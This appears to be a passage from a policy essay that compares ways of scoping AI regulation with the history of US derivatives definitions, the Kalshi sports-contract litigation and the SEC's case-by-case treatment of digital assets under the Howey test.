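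The bureau's earlier attempt to control models depended much more on a disputed threshold. In January 2025 it issued export controls on the parameters of advanced closed models, those whose developers keep the parameters private. The controls were to start with models trained on at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The government never enforced them, and the November rule rescinded them. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below the threshold, so the controls would have let Anthropic export their parameters without a licence. The chip rule will have its own problems as chips and methods improve, but a more efficient model doesn't change how many chips a data centre rents out.

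### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about activity rules is that they cover too many people. Colorado's law applies to landlords and employers who have never thought of themselves as users of regulated technology, and Ball and Ramakrishnan had the same worry about the Texas bill on automated decisions. One answer is to keep the duty that applies to everyone light. Suppose 3,000 organisations run agents that might count as AI researchers. A $2,000 notice from each would cost $6 million in total. A $500,000 audit of each would cost $1.5 billion, most of it spent checking harmless projects. California's proposal to test the models of all AI companies at every stage would therefore need very different tests for different companies.

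Reporting rules burden small developers more, because a report costs a company of ten about as much to write as a company of ten thousand. The usual remedy is a de minimis exemption, which excuses those who do little of the regulated activity. US law has one for swap dealers. For AI, the exemption should depend on the amount of activity, not the size of the company. A five-person start-up that spends $35 million on research agents should have to report them, while a large retailer that runs two agents shouldn't.

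Exemptions for small-scale activity suit some acts better than others. The danger from automated research probably grows with its scale, so a small programme can safely be exempted. Publishing parameters is different, because releasing a single dangerous model can do all the harm. The California Legislature has accepted that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risks. Exempting anyone who publishes fewer than three models a year would be easy to administer, but it wouldn't protect anyone from such a release.

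Uncertainty is a burden too, especially when the penalties are high. A safe harbour reduces it by protecting anyone who takes certain steps from penalties. Colorado's law offers something similar until 2030, giving a company 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. The Attorney General also said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that such a statement doesn't bind future officials, and wanted the policy written into the rules with a clear definition of "repeated". The sample rule could protect anyone who sends in a notice when unsure whether their work counts as AI research. The state would receive some unnecessary notices, but they would cost it very little.

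A harder objection to answer is that people outside a company can see little of what conduct rules would regulate. A customer can check whether a model is registered before buying it, but a developer using its own model for research has no customer to do this. Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check registration for internal use. To check compliance with the sample rule, inspectors could compare notices with cloud bills, and with electricity use where a company owns its chips. They would also need access to logs, and employees who report violations would need protection.

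Safe harbours can also be too generous. A 60-day correction period makes sense when a bank forgets to explain a refused loan, because it can still send the explanation. A developer that publishes the parameters of a dangerous model can't undo the release, so a rule on publication should protect only developers that test first.

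## What happened when Congress defined derivatives, excluded them and defined them again?

Since 1974 Congress has tried four ways of deciding which derivatives the law covers. It began with a definition broad enough to cover almost anything. In 1992 it let the CFTC exempt contracts without first deciding what they were, and in 2000 it excluded most swaps from the law altogether. After the financial crisis it wrote a new definition of swaps and regulated swap dealing.

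### Everything except onions

Before 1974 Congress regulated futures by listing the goods, so it had to amend the list to cover each new market. The 1922 list had seven crops, including wheat, corn and oats. *Digital and Digitized Assets* (Marcus, Levine and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Congress added cotton, butter, eggs and potatoes in 1936 and frozen concentrated orange juice in 1968.

The 1974 Act, which created the CFTC, kept the list and added all other goods and articles except onions. It also added all services, rights and interests in which anyone traded futures, then or later. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. SEC* (1982) that "literally anything other than onions" could now become a commodity once somebody traded futures on it. Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over futures, with a clause meant to preserve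 the SEC's existing powers, but didn't define a futures contract.

The two agencies were in conflict within a year. In 1975 the CFTC approved futures on Ginnie Mae certificates, which pay investors a share of the income from a pool of government-backed home loans. The certificates were already securities, and the new futures made them commodities as well. In 1981 the SEC approved options on the same certificates at a rival exchange. The Chicago Board of Trade sold about 2.3 million Ginnie Mae futures that year, each on $100,000 of mortgages, and it went to court to block the options.

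Much of the case depended on the word "involving". The CFTC had exclusive power over options "involving" futures contracts. The SEC took this to mean only options on futures, which would leave it free to regulate options on the certificates themselves. The judges thought Congress meant something wider, partly because an earlier draft had covered transactions "relating to" futures. They ruled in March 1982 that only the CFTC could permit the options. The CFTC had suspended trading in such options in 1978 because of persistent abuses, and the ban was still in force, so nobody could trade them.

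By then the agencies had agreed that the SEC should regulate these options. Their chairmen, John Shad of the SEC and Philip Johnson of the CFTC, made the deal in 1981, and in February 1982 the CFTC proposed a rule to protect it from the court's decision. The court held that agencies can't change their jurisdiction by agreement. An official complained in a speech published by the SEC (1982) that the ruling had defeated the proposed rule too.

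Congress then enacted the deal, known as the Shad-Johnson accord, with few changes. The agency that regulated a product would also regulate options on it. The CFTC could approve futures on broad share indexes, subject to an SEC veto. The accord banned futures on a single company's shares because the agencies feared traders would use them to get around securities law, which had stricter rules on matters such as insider trading.

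The agencies intended the ban to be temporary and planned to study it after five years. According to GAO's *CFTC and SEC* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, the study never happened because the market falls of 1987 and 1989 gave officials more urgent things to study. Meanwhile, investors could get much the same exposure from other products. Suppose an investor buys an option to buy a share at $50 and sells someone else an option to sell her that share at $50. Leaving aside what the options cost, she gains $10 if the share ends at $60 and loses $10 if it ends at $40, as she would with a future at $50. By 2000, US exchanges listed options on more than 2,600 stocks, and nine foreign exchanges traded single-stock futures.

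### The index participation

In February 1988 the Philadelphia Stock Exchange asked the SEC for permission to trade a new product called the index participation. The buyer paid in cash at the start, as if buying shares. The seller promised to pay the value of a share index on a set day each quarter if the buyer chose to cash out, and made quarterly payments in place of dividends. The seller didn't have to own any shares. For the buyer this was very similar to owning a fund, while the seller had nearly the same obligation as someone who had sold a future. The SEC decided that the product was a security and approved it in April 1989, and the Chicago futures exchanges sued.

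In the Seventh Circuit's *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989), Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the court had to decide "whether tetrahedrons belong in square or round holes". He found that the product had some features of a security and some of a future, but not all the features of either. The statute gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over anything that was both, so the court set aside the SEC's approval.

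The SEC had argued that the futures exchanges had never offered to trade the product, so calling it a future would kill it. Easterbrook replied that a contract's nature can't depend on who proposes to trade it, and that if investors wanted the product, some exchange would supply it. His legal point is hard to answer, but the SEC's prediction was more accurate. The stock exchanges limited trading within days of the ruling, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Prompts Limit on Trading of 'Stock Baskets'* reported. By March 1990 trading had stopped in the United States and begun in Toronto, according to Treasury testimony in the SEC Historical Society's *Administration Statements Regarding the "Exclusivity Clause"* (1991). American investors got something similar in 1993, when the American Stock Exchange launched a fund that was plainly a security because it tracked the S&P 500 by owning the shares.

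A narrower definition of futures would have caused a different problem, because neither agency could have allowed trading in some products. Easterbrook's example was an index participation based on wheat prices instead of share prices. On the SEC's reading it wouldn't be a future, because the buyer paid in full at the start, and it obviously wasn't a share. The broad reading closed that gap, but it gave the CFTC every hybrid of a future and a security, even one that stock exchanges had designed for people who wanted to own shares.

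Easterbrook thought the same dispute would recur with each new instrument unless Congress merged the agencies or divided their work by function, and he doubted that a functional division would hold because "new instruments will appear at any border". The exclusivity clause caused the harm more than the breadth of "commodity" did. Two agencies can share a product that meets both their definitions, and the CFTC itself argued that having two regulators helps innovation because a new product needs approval from only one of them. The clause removed that benefit by making approval from the wrong agency ineffective.

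### Exempting swaps without classifying them

A swap could be void if a court decided it was a future. The law required futures to trade on an approved exchange, and a future traded anywhere else was illegal and unenforceable. Swaps were private deals. Suppose a company agrees to pay a bank 8% a year on $100 million and to receive a floating rate in return. If the floating rate falls to 5%, the company owes the bank a net $3 million a year, which gives it a reason to argue that the swap was an illegal future. The CFTC announced in 1989 that it would not treat certain swaps as futures, but a company could still make that argument in court.

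An oil case showed that the danger was real. In December 1985 a Bermuda company, Transnor, bought two cargoes of North Sea crude at an average of $24.50 a barrel for delivery in March. By the end of March the price had fallen to $13.80. Transnor refused the oil and sued several producers, alleging that they had conspired to push the price down. In *Transnor (Bermuda) v. BP North America Petroleum* (1990), Judge William Conner of the Southern District of New York noted that 95% of trades in this market were for speculation or hedging and did not call for delivery. He let the case proceed and found that the contracts were futures. Because none of them traded on a US futures exchange, the ruling put the legality of the whole market in doubt.

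In September 1990 the CFTC tried to rescue the oil market by declaring that its contracts were forwards, which the law had long excluded. Forwards are commercial sales with delivery at a later date. West (1990), in *Dissent of Commissioner West*, objected that this stretched the term too far, because forwards had always been for businesses that expected to deliver or receive the goods. In the oil market, investment banks and trading companies made about 57% of the sales, and Exxon had asked the CFTC to accept that a contract could be a forward even if nobody intended to deliver. West also doubted how much harm the April 1990 ruling had done. Trading that month was higher than a year earlier, and it rose from June to July and again in August.

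West was right that if an agency reinterprets a definition to protect one market, the new meaning applies to every other market too. But West's alternative would have left the oil traders exposed to lawsuits over contracts they had already made.

Congress found a better method in the Futures Trading Practices Act of 1992, which added section 4(c) to the Commodity Exchange Act. Section 4(c) let the CFTC exempt any contract from all but one of the statute's provisions, if the exemption served the public interest and the parties belonged to classes listed in the act, such as banks. The CFTC could attach any conditions it thought appropriate. GAO's *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) explains that, according to the legislative history, the CFTC could exempt a contract without first determining that the contract was a future.

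The CFTC used the power in January 1993 to exempt swaps that met four conditions:

- Both parties had to be eligible, which meant institutions such as banks and insurers, companies that met a financial minimum such as a net worth above $1 million, or individuals with more than $10 million in assets.
- The main economic terms could not be standardized.
- Each party's creditworthiness had to matter to the other, which ruled out the kind of clearing house that stands between buyers and sellers of futures.
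- The parties could not trade the swap on an exchange or similar facility.

The exemption didn't settle whether a swap was a future, but it made the answer matter much less.

| | If a court finds that the swap is a future | If it finds that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exemption | Illegal, so the losing party may refuse to pay | Enforceable |
| After, if the swap meets the conditions | Enforceable, and futures rules on fraud and manipulation apply | Enforceable, and those rules don't apply |

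In the second row, the losing party has to pay whether or not the swap is a future, so it gains nothing by arguing about the label. The label still matters to someone who says the other side cheated, because the CFTC kept its rules against fraud and manipulation only for swaps that were futures. The CFTC could have made the label irrelevant here too by making honest dealing a condition of the exemption for all swaps. In April 1993 it also exempted energy contracts, including the oil contracts from the Transnor case.

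### Where the exemption fell short

The provision that the CFTC could not waive contained the Shad-Johnson accord. If a swap based on a company's shares was really a future, it broke the ban on single-stock futures, and the CFTC could not exempt it. Traders in these equity swaps had to keep relying on the CFTC's 1989 statement. Section 4(c) therefore removed the need to classify most swaps, but not equity swaps, which were the closest to the CFTC's old dispute with the SEC.

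The conditions also described the market as it stood in 1993. Clearing houses reduce the danger that one party's failure will bring down others, but a swap that went through one lost its exemption. To clear swaps for American firms, the London Clearing House had to petition for its own exemption, which the CFTC granted nine months later, in March 1999. Two futures exchanges, whose contracts did much the same job as swaps, asked in 1993 for similar freedom when only professionals were trading. The exemption the CFTC offered them was so much narrower that by 1999 no exchange had applied to use it.

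In May 1998 the CFTC, under Brooksley Born, asked the public whether the exemption was still suitable and whether the market needed more oversight. It said the request didn't change any existing contract, but the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected. They worried that the CFTC might add new conditions. They also worried that its questions implied swaps might be futures, which threatened equity swaps because the CFTC had no power to exempt them. At a discussion for Congress in February 1999, one participant said that clients had inundated his firm with calls about whether their contracts were enforceable. By then, Congress had barred the CFTC from issuing new rules on swaps until the end of March 1999.

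Meanwhile, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that traded heavily in derivatives, had nearly failed. In September 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a meeting that led private firms to rescue it. The CFTC had seen nothing alarming in the fund's annual accounts for 1997, and it took the episode as evidence that private derivatives posed risks that nobody could see.

Section 4(c) did what Congress wanted in one respect. According to an industry association that GAO cites, no court had found any swap to be a future by 1999, and the market had kept growing without a definition. But the CFTC had used the power only to remove duties. It could have required dealers to report their positions in return for the exemption, and officials would then have known more about the market when they debated it in 1998. Instead they had to start by asking whether to regulate at all, and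 by then a large industry depended on swaps staying unregulated.

### The exclusion of 2000

At the February 1999 discussion, one participant had proposed regulating by activity instead of by institution or product, with stronger protection for unsophisticated customers. Congress preferred to settle the argument about swaps by excluding them from the Commodity Exchange Act. The President's Working Group, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, had recommended this in November 1999 for most swaps between sophisticated parties. Born had left by then, and the CFTC agreed. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the plan, a member said that the Working Group also wanted lighter rules for futures exchanges.

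The Commodity Futures Modernization Act became law in December 2000. It excluded swaps on interest rates, currencies and other financial measures if both parties were "eligible contract participants", a category much like the one in the 1993 exemption. Swaps on energy and metals remained subject to somewhat more regulation. The SEC kept its power to punish fraud in swaps based on securities but could not write rules to prevent it.

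Congress also ended the ban on single-stock futures and put them under both agencies. The supposedly temporary ban had lasted almost eighteen years, and US trading in these futures remained small after it ended. The last American exchange that specialised in them closed in 2020. Futures on narrow share indexes also went to both agencies, while those on broad indexes stayed with the CFTC, so regulation depended on how a broad index was defined. A CFTC synopsis of its agreement with the SEC gives one set of tests: at least ten stocks, none of them more than 30% of the index, and the largest five no more than 60% together, with a further test for the smallest. Cutting one company's share of an index from 31% to 30% could therefore move futures on that index from joint regulation to the CFTC alone.

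The 1993 exemption and the 2000 exclusion had similar immediate effects on an ordinary interest-rate swap, but the exclusion was harder to reverse. The CFTC could have tightened its own exemption after asking for comments, though its attempt to seek them had gone badly. Once Congress had excluded swaps by statute, only another statute could bring them back under the CFTC's authority. This appealed to the banks, which had wanted protection from the CFTC as well as from their own customers.

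### AIG and the argument over blame

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which collects figures from central banks, measures the private derivatives market by notional amount, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. This greatly overstates what they can lose. In the earlier example, the notional amount was $100 million but only $3 million a year changed hands. By this measure, the world market was $47.5 trillion in March 1995 and $69.9 trillion in June 1998, although the BIS changed its method between those dates. Before the Act, the market grew roughly 13% a year from June 1998 to reach about $95 trillion at the end of 2000. After the Act, it grew roughly 30% a year to reach more than $670 trillion in mid-2008.

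Some of the new business was in credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to repay its debts. The amount outstanding grew from less than $1 trillion in 2000 to about $58 trillion by the end of 2007. A unit of the insurer AIG sold swaps on nearly $80 billion of securities backed largely by home loans. It did not have to hold capital against the swaps as it would have for ordinary insurance. When house prices fell and credit agencies downgraded AIG in September 2008, its customers demanded collateral that it didn't have. The company lost $99 billion in 2008, including almost $29 billion on these swaps, and the government committed up to $182 billion to keep it from failing.

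The Center for American Progress' *Congress Must Not Provide Statutory Carveouts for Crypto Assets* argues against the exclusion. It says that Congress exempted a new product in the name of innovation and legal certainty, that people immediately used it to speculate, and that the market grew sevenfold before it helped cause the worst financial crisis in nearly a century. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, took a similar view in 2011. Its majority treated the 2000 Act as a key turning point, while Peter Wallison, one of the dissenters, blamed government housing policy instead.

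The growth figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover the whole world, including London, where the Act didn't apply, and because most of the increase was in interest-rate swaps, which had little to do with the crash. AIG also lost about $21 billion by lending out securities and investing the proceeds in mortgage bonds, and no change to derivatives law would have prevented that. The Act didn't repeal any working limit on swaps either. The CFTC had already exempted them from nearly all its rules in 1993, and three other agencies and Congress had opposed its attempt to reconsider.

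The Act took away regulators' chance to respond as the market changed. A regulator with the CFTC's old powers might have noticed around 2004 that AIG was selling a great deal of protection on mortgages, and could have required it to set aside collateral. It might not have done so, given how the agencies behaved in 1998. I therefore think the exclusion helps explain why AIG's losses grew so large without anyone stopping them, but was not a main cause of the housing crash.

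Excluding derivatives from regulation depended on definitions as much as regulating them would have. Congress had to define which parties were sophisticated enough to qualify and which products counted as financial. It wrote those definitions for the swaps that existed in 2000, and the market for credit default swaps on mortgage securities later grew under the exclusion without any official deciding that the exclusion should cover them.

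### Defining swaps and regulating dealers

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 brought swaps back under regulation with a definition designed to leave nothing out. According to Marcus and colleagues, it covers options on rates, currencies, commodities and almost any other financial interest, as well as exchanges of payments that transfer a financial risk without transferring the underlying asset. It also covers contracts that pay out depending on whether an event with economic consequences happens, which is the wording at issue in the later dispute over prediction markets. Anything the trade comes to call a swap is included, as is any combination of these. Congress also excluded film box-office receipts from the definition of "commodity", which until then had excluded only onions.

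Read literally, the definition covers many contracts that are not usually called swaps. Fire insurance fits the definition because it pays out if an event with economic consequences happens. A household that pays a heating-oil supplier for a price cap has bought something like an option on a commodity. The CFTC and the SEC had to explain in joint rules that ordinary insurance and consumer contracts of this kind were not swaps. The rules defining dealers and other participants took up about 170 pages of the Federal Register in May 2012, and those defining the products took up about 160 more in August.

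Some of those pages were necessary because Congress had divided swaps between the two agencies again. The SEC got "security-based swaps", those based on a single security or loan or a narrow index of securities, and the CFTC got most of the rest. For example, the SEC regulates a credit default swap on one carmaker, and the CFTC regulates one on an index of 125 companies. Contracts with features of both can fall under both agencies, which avoids the result in the index participation case. But a bank that sells both kinds of swap has to follow two sets of rules, and the SEC didn't begin registering dealers in security-based swaps until 2021.

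The Act places its heaviest duties on swap dealers, which it defines by what they do. A firm is a swap dealer if it holds itself out as one, makes a market in swaps, regularly enters into swaps for its own account in the ordinary course of business, or does things that make it commonly known as a dealer. Dealers must register and meet standards for capital, collateral and conduct. An airline that uses swaps to fix its fuel costs generally isn't a dealer, however large it is. It must still make sure its swaps are reported to a central database, because the reporting duty covers every swap. Regulators therefore get information about the whole market, while most of the burden falls on dealers.

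The Act also required the agencies to exempt firms that do only a little dealing. In December 2010 they proposed a limit of $100 million in notional amount over twelve months. One swap of the size in the earlier example would have used up the whole limit. Banks and energy companies objected that the rule would cover firms that posed no danger, and in April 2012 the agencies settled on $8 billion, eighty times as much. The CFTC's limit was supposed to fall to $3 billion, but in 2018 the agency made the $8 billion limit permanent. A firm has to add its affiliates' dealing to its own, so it can't stay under the limit by splitting the business among subsidiaries.

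Notional amount is a crude measure of risk. A firm that sells $7 billion of long-term credit protection stays under the limit, and one that arranges $9 billion of three-month interest-rate swaps exceeds it, though the first could lose far more. But because the limit was a number, the agencies could multiply it by eighty without reopening the meaning of "swap" or "dealer". Arguments over those words took much longer to settle. The Act gave the agencies about a year to write the main rules, but they took two years to finish defining swaps, and firms did not have to start registering as dealers until that definition took effect in October 2012.

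## Why are prediction markets still disputed under a broad definition of swaps?

Congress intended its 2010 definition of a swap to be comprehensive, but by late 2026 federal appeals courts disagreed about whether it covers a bet on a football game. The dispute is over event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Prediction markets are exchanges that list these contracts on elections, the weather and, above all, sport.

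Suppose a contract pays $1 if the Raiders win on Sunday. One trader buys "yes" for 60 cents and another buys "no" for 40 cents. Whoever is right collects the dollar, so the first trader stands to make 40 cents and the second 60 cents. The price of "yes" is also a forecast, because 60 cents is fair only if the team has about a 60% chance of winning. Traders can also sell before the game ends. If "yes" has risen to 80 cents by half-time, the first trader can sell and make 20 cents whatever the final result.

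Most of the litigation concerns Kalshi, an exchange that the CFTC licensed in 2020. Kalshi started listing sports contracts in January 2025, and they brought in 95% of its revenue that year, according to the Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026). Kalshi advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 ...". State governments normally decide whether sports betting is legal and on what terms. According to the Tennessee Attorney General (2026), companies such as FanDuel and DraftKings sell the same kinds of products in Tennessee and must hold a licence, protect consumers and pay tax. Kalshi argues that state gambling laws don't apply to it because its contracts are swaps, and federal law gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on exchanges it licenses.

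### Does a football result fit the definition?

The definition includes contracts that pay out depending on "an event or contingency associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". In April 2026, the Third Circuit held 2–1 in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* that a game's result fits those words. Sponsors, advertisers, television networks and local communities can gain or lose money from the result, and the statute requires only a "potential" consequence. Even the dissenting judge, Jane Roth, thought the contracts "fit comfortably" within the definition on a plain reading, though she doubted that Congress could have meant it so literally.

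Some people could use these contracts to reduce risk, as businesses do with other derivatives. Suppose a bar next to a stadium takes an extra $20,000 when the team reaches the play-offs. If a contract that pays $1 when the team misses them costs 50 cents, the owner can buy 20,000 contracts for $10,000. She then ends up $10,000 ahead whether or not the team gets there. Nevada argues that sports contracts mostly do the opposite, creating new risk for ordinary consumers. That is probably true of most buyers, but whether a contract meets this part of the definition depends on the event, not on the buyer's reasons. An interest-rate swap, for example, is still a swap when a company enters it purely to speculate.

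The Ninth Circuit read the same words more narrowly in August. It thought that people call the World Series an event, but not the Dodgers' winning it. It also held that an event must be inherently connected with an economic consequence, because almost anything eventually affects somebody's finances. Judge Kenneth Lee agreed. He accepted that a New York Mets defeat might increase beer sales to unhappy fans, but thought it fanciful that Congress had that kind of consequence in mind.

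The first argument is weaker because the winner of an election is also an outcome, so it would probably exclude the election contracts that the court sent back to the trial judge. The second argument is more persuasive, but it doesn't settle how large an event's economic effects must be for a contract on it to count as a swap. The choice of a Super Bowl host city has large and obvious economic effects, one of a baseball team's 162 games in a season doesn't, and a championship is somewhere in between.

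### The special rule on gaming

Congress expected that some event contracts would be objectionable. A special rule in the 2010 Act lets the CFTC bar those it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is illegal under federal or state law, or something similar. The CFTC then went further by adopting Regulation 40.11, which prohibited contracts on the listed subjects outright.

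The prohibition was easy to get around, because an exchange can list a new contract without the CFTC's approval. It certifies that the contract complies with the law and can start trading it the next business day. The CFTC may then open a 90-day review, but it never opened one for Kalshi's sports contracts.

The CFTC had been stricter about elections. In 2023 it barred Kalshi's contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, partly because it said they involved gaming. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that the contracts involved elections, which were neither gaming nor illegal activity. An appeals court refused to keep the ban in force while it heard the CFTC's appeal, and the agency dropped the appeal in 2025.

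In its brief in that appeal, Kalshi said that "gaming" meant games, and gave the Super Bowl and the Kentucky Derby as examples. It also said that Congress did not want sports betting on derivatives markets. Kalshi was offering such betting within months. The Ninth Circuit quoted the brief and agreed with it.

The special rule also gives Kalshi one of its better arguments. If no contract that involves gaming can be a swap, it is hard to see why Congress gave the CFTC a power to ban such contracts. Lee said this gave him pause. One answer is that a contract on the price of Super Bowl tickets could be a swap, since a price is plainly economic, and could still involve gaming. The CFTC could then use its power to ban that contract, even if contracts on the score were not swaps.

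### How the appeals courts split

In early 2025 several states ordered Kalshi to stop, and it asked federal courts to block the orders. The trial judges disagreed with each other, and the one in Nevada granted Kalshi protection in April 2025 but withdrew it later that year. Four appeals courts have since ruled on whether Kalshi should be protected while its lawsuits continue, so they judged which side would probably win.

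In *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), the Sixth Circuit ruled against Kalshi, holding that it had not shown its contracts were swaps and, separately, that federal law would leave Ohio's and Tennessee's gambling laws in force even if they were. According to *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland* (Tupikova, 2026), the two judges in the Fourth Circuit majority also ruled against Kalshi, though their reasons differed.

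| Court | Date in 2026 | State | Vote | Is a contract on a game a swap? | Can the state apply its gambling law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | 6 April | New Jersey | 2–1 | Yes | No |
| Ninth Circuit | 28 August | Nevada | 3–0 | Probably not | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | 25 September | Ohio and Tennessee | 3–0 | Kalshi has not shown that it is | Yes, even if it is a swap |
| Fourth Circuit | 17 November | Maryland | 2–1 | Majority divided in its reasoning | Yes |

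Ohio's lawyer argued that "exclusive jurisdiction" was meant to shut out other federal regulators, not the states, according to the gambling news site InGame. The long conflict between the CFTC and the SEC over that phrase gives this some support. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Kalshi but rejected that reading. It thought "exclusive" shuts out everyone else, including the states, so Nevada would have lost if the contracts had been swaps.

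After the Maryland ruling, Kalshi said that its opponents had "no unified coherent legal argument" (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*, Reuters). Its opponents' arguments do vary, but this helps Kalshi less than the company suggests. Kalshi needs the courts to accept both that its contracts are swaps and that federal law on swaps overrides state gambling law, so a state can win by defeating either claim.

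The dispute is now also between governments. In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. In *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, Vladeck (2026) counted three petitions before the Supreme Court on 9 November and expected the justices to have to step in, perhaps this term. According to Tupikova (2026) in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, Ohio and 38 other states had already urged the Court to hear New Jersey's case.

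### One market or fifty

Supporters of Kalshi's position say a national market needs one definition. According to the Third Circuit, exchanges faced a patchwork of state regulation before 1974, and Congress created the CFTC to replace it. If any state could ban a derivative by calling it gambling, a bank in one state might be unable to sell an interest-rate contract that was legal in another. A larger market also tends to produce better prices, because more people with different information trade in it.

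The states can accept nearly all of this, including the need for a single national definition, without accepting that the definition should include football contracts. The Ninth Circuit itself said that a state could not regulate interest-rate or weather swaps on a licensed exchange. It is also possible to follow different state rules, since Nevada's licensed betting companies already use customers' locations to decide who can bet.

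Opponents argue that a broad definition would also cover everyday bets. Federal law bars ordinary people from entering into swaps except on a licensed exchange. If a contract on the Raiders is a swap, a bet on the Raiders at Caesars is presumably one too, and everyone who places it breaks federal law. Roth thought the same reasoning could apply to a bet between neighbours on a game of ping-pong. The majority called such cases far-fetched and noted that Congress had let the CFTC and the SEC "further define" swaps, a power the agencies had used to exclude consumer contracts. The Ninth Circuit answered that regulators would need to exclude ping-pong bets only if Congress's definition already covered them.

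Federal law in 2010 makes it even harder to believe that Congress meant to include sports betting. A 1992 statute barred most states from authorising sports betting until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2018. On Kalshi's reading, a Wall Street reform bill opened the way to sports betting on national exchanges while that ban was still in force. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC when Congress drafted the swaps provisions, told the Sixth Circuit that Congress did not intend to make the agency a national betting regulator (Keely, 2026, *Gensler Tells 6th Circ. 'Sports Bets Aren't Swaps'*). Kalshi's best reply is that courts apply the words Congress passed, and that Congress chose very broad ones.

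### The CFTC rewrites its rules

The CFTC supports Kalshi and has been changing its rules while the cases continue. In October 2026 it excluded licensed sportsbooks from the swap definition and proposed to write event contracts into it, according to *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026). The exclusion addresses the problem of the customer at Caesars, but it also means that whether a bet on a game is a swap can depend on whether an exchange or a sportsbook offers it. Judge Easterbrook rejected that kind of distinction in the index participation case.

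Kalshi has asked the full Sixth Circuit to reconsider the September ruling, arguing that the CFTC's proposals "substantially undermine" it, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*. Federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute since 2024, but the CFTC has a better case than most agencies because Congress expressly gave it a role in defining swaps. But a new definition wouldn't remove the court's other ground for its ruling, that state gambling law applies to these contracts whether or not they are swaps.

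On 4 December the CFTC approved a final rule amending regulation 40.11, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) describes the rule as replacing the blanket bans with a two-step public interest test. The Ninth Circuit had relied partly on the old ban, which it said would bind Kalshi until the CFTC changed it. The amendment therefore weakens one basis for Nevada's victory, but not the court's narrower reading of "swap".

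### Where a broad definition stops

The broad 2010 definition closed the gap that the 2000 exclusion had left for new products. A new event contract on a licensed exchange now has a federal regulator from its first day. The CFTC is also extending its oversight by requiring exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

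The dispute over sports contracts comes from combining the broad definition of swaps with the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction. Because an exchange can certify its own contracts, Kalshi's reading would let a company escape state law by listing a product overnight. The Ninth Circuit gave the example of life insurance, which pays out on an event with obvious financial consequences. If Kalshi listed a policy and the CFTC did nothing, the court doubted anyone would think all 50 states had lost the power to regulate it.

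Congress could have kept the broad definition and let states apply their gambling laws as well. Calling a football contract a swap would then have added federal duties for Kalshi without removing state ones. Federal AI bills that would override state laws raise a similar dispute. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, would help determine which state duties on AI developers remained in force.

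## What did it cost to classify digital assets case by case?

Securities law also defines "security" very broadly, and from 2017 to early 2025 the SEC applied that definition to digital assets mainly through individual lawsuits. A digital asset, or token, is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. People use some tokens as money and others to pay for a service, and companies sell many of them to raise funds. Anyone who sells a security to the public must normally register it with the SEC and publish information about the business behind it, so a company that sells tokens needs to know whether they are securities.

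### The Howey test

The Securities Act of 1933 lists securities such as shares and bonds, but it also covers "investment contracts", which Congress didn't define. The standard definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). The Howey Company sold strips of Florida orange grove, often to guests at its hotel. Most buyers were business or professional people from other states, and 31 of 42 bought less than five acres. A sister company offered to farm the land, usually for ten years. It pooled the fruit, sold it and paid each owner a share of the profit.

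Two lower courts had treated this as a land sale plus a farming contract. The Supreme Court decided that the buyers were really investing in a fruit business. Under what lawyers now call the Howey test, a transaction is an investment contract if it has four elements:

- A person invests money.
- The money goes into a common enterprise.
- The person expects a profit.
- The profit is to come from the efforts of the promoter or a third party.

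The Court required profits to come "solely" from the efforts of others, but later courts have relaxed that word. The test applies to the whole arrangement, not just the thing sold. A farmer who buys a grove to grow oranges has bought land, whereas Howey's typical customer bought a row or two of trees, had no right to enter the land to market the crop, and expected a share of the profits.

The SEC preferred this kind of standard to a list because promoters can see from a list what to avoid. If Congress had listed "tokens sold before the network is built", a promoter could have built a crude network first, or given some tokens away and sold the rest later. Neither change would avoid the Howey test if buyers still put in money and relied on the promoter for a profit. The U.S. Department of Justice made the general argument in its brief in SEC v. Edwards, quoting the Supreme Court's view that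 Congress meant to regulate investments "by whatever name they are called". The company in that case sold payphones to the public and leased them back for a fixed payment of about 14% a year. An appeals court thought a fixed payment didn't count as a profit under Howey, but in 2004 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

The SEC also needed no new law to use the test, which was 71 years old when the agency first applied it to tokens. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, believed that the test covered the vast majority of tokens, according to Fortune (2024).

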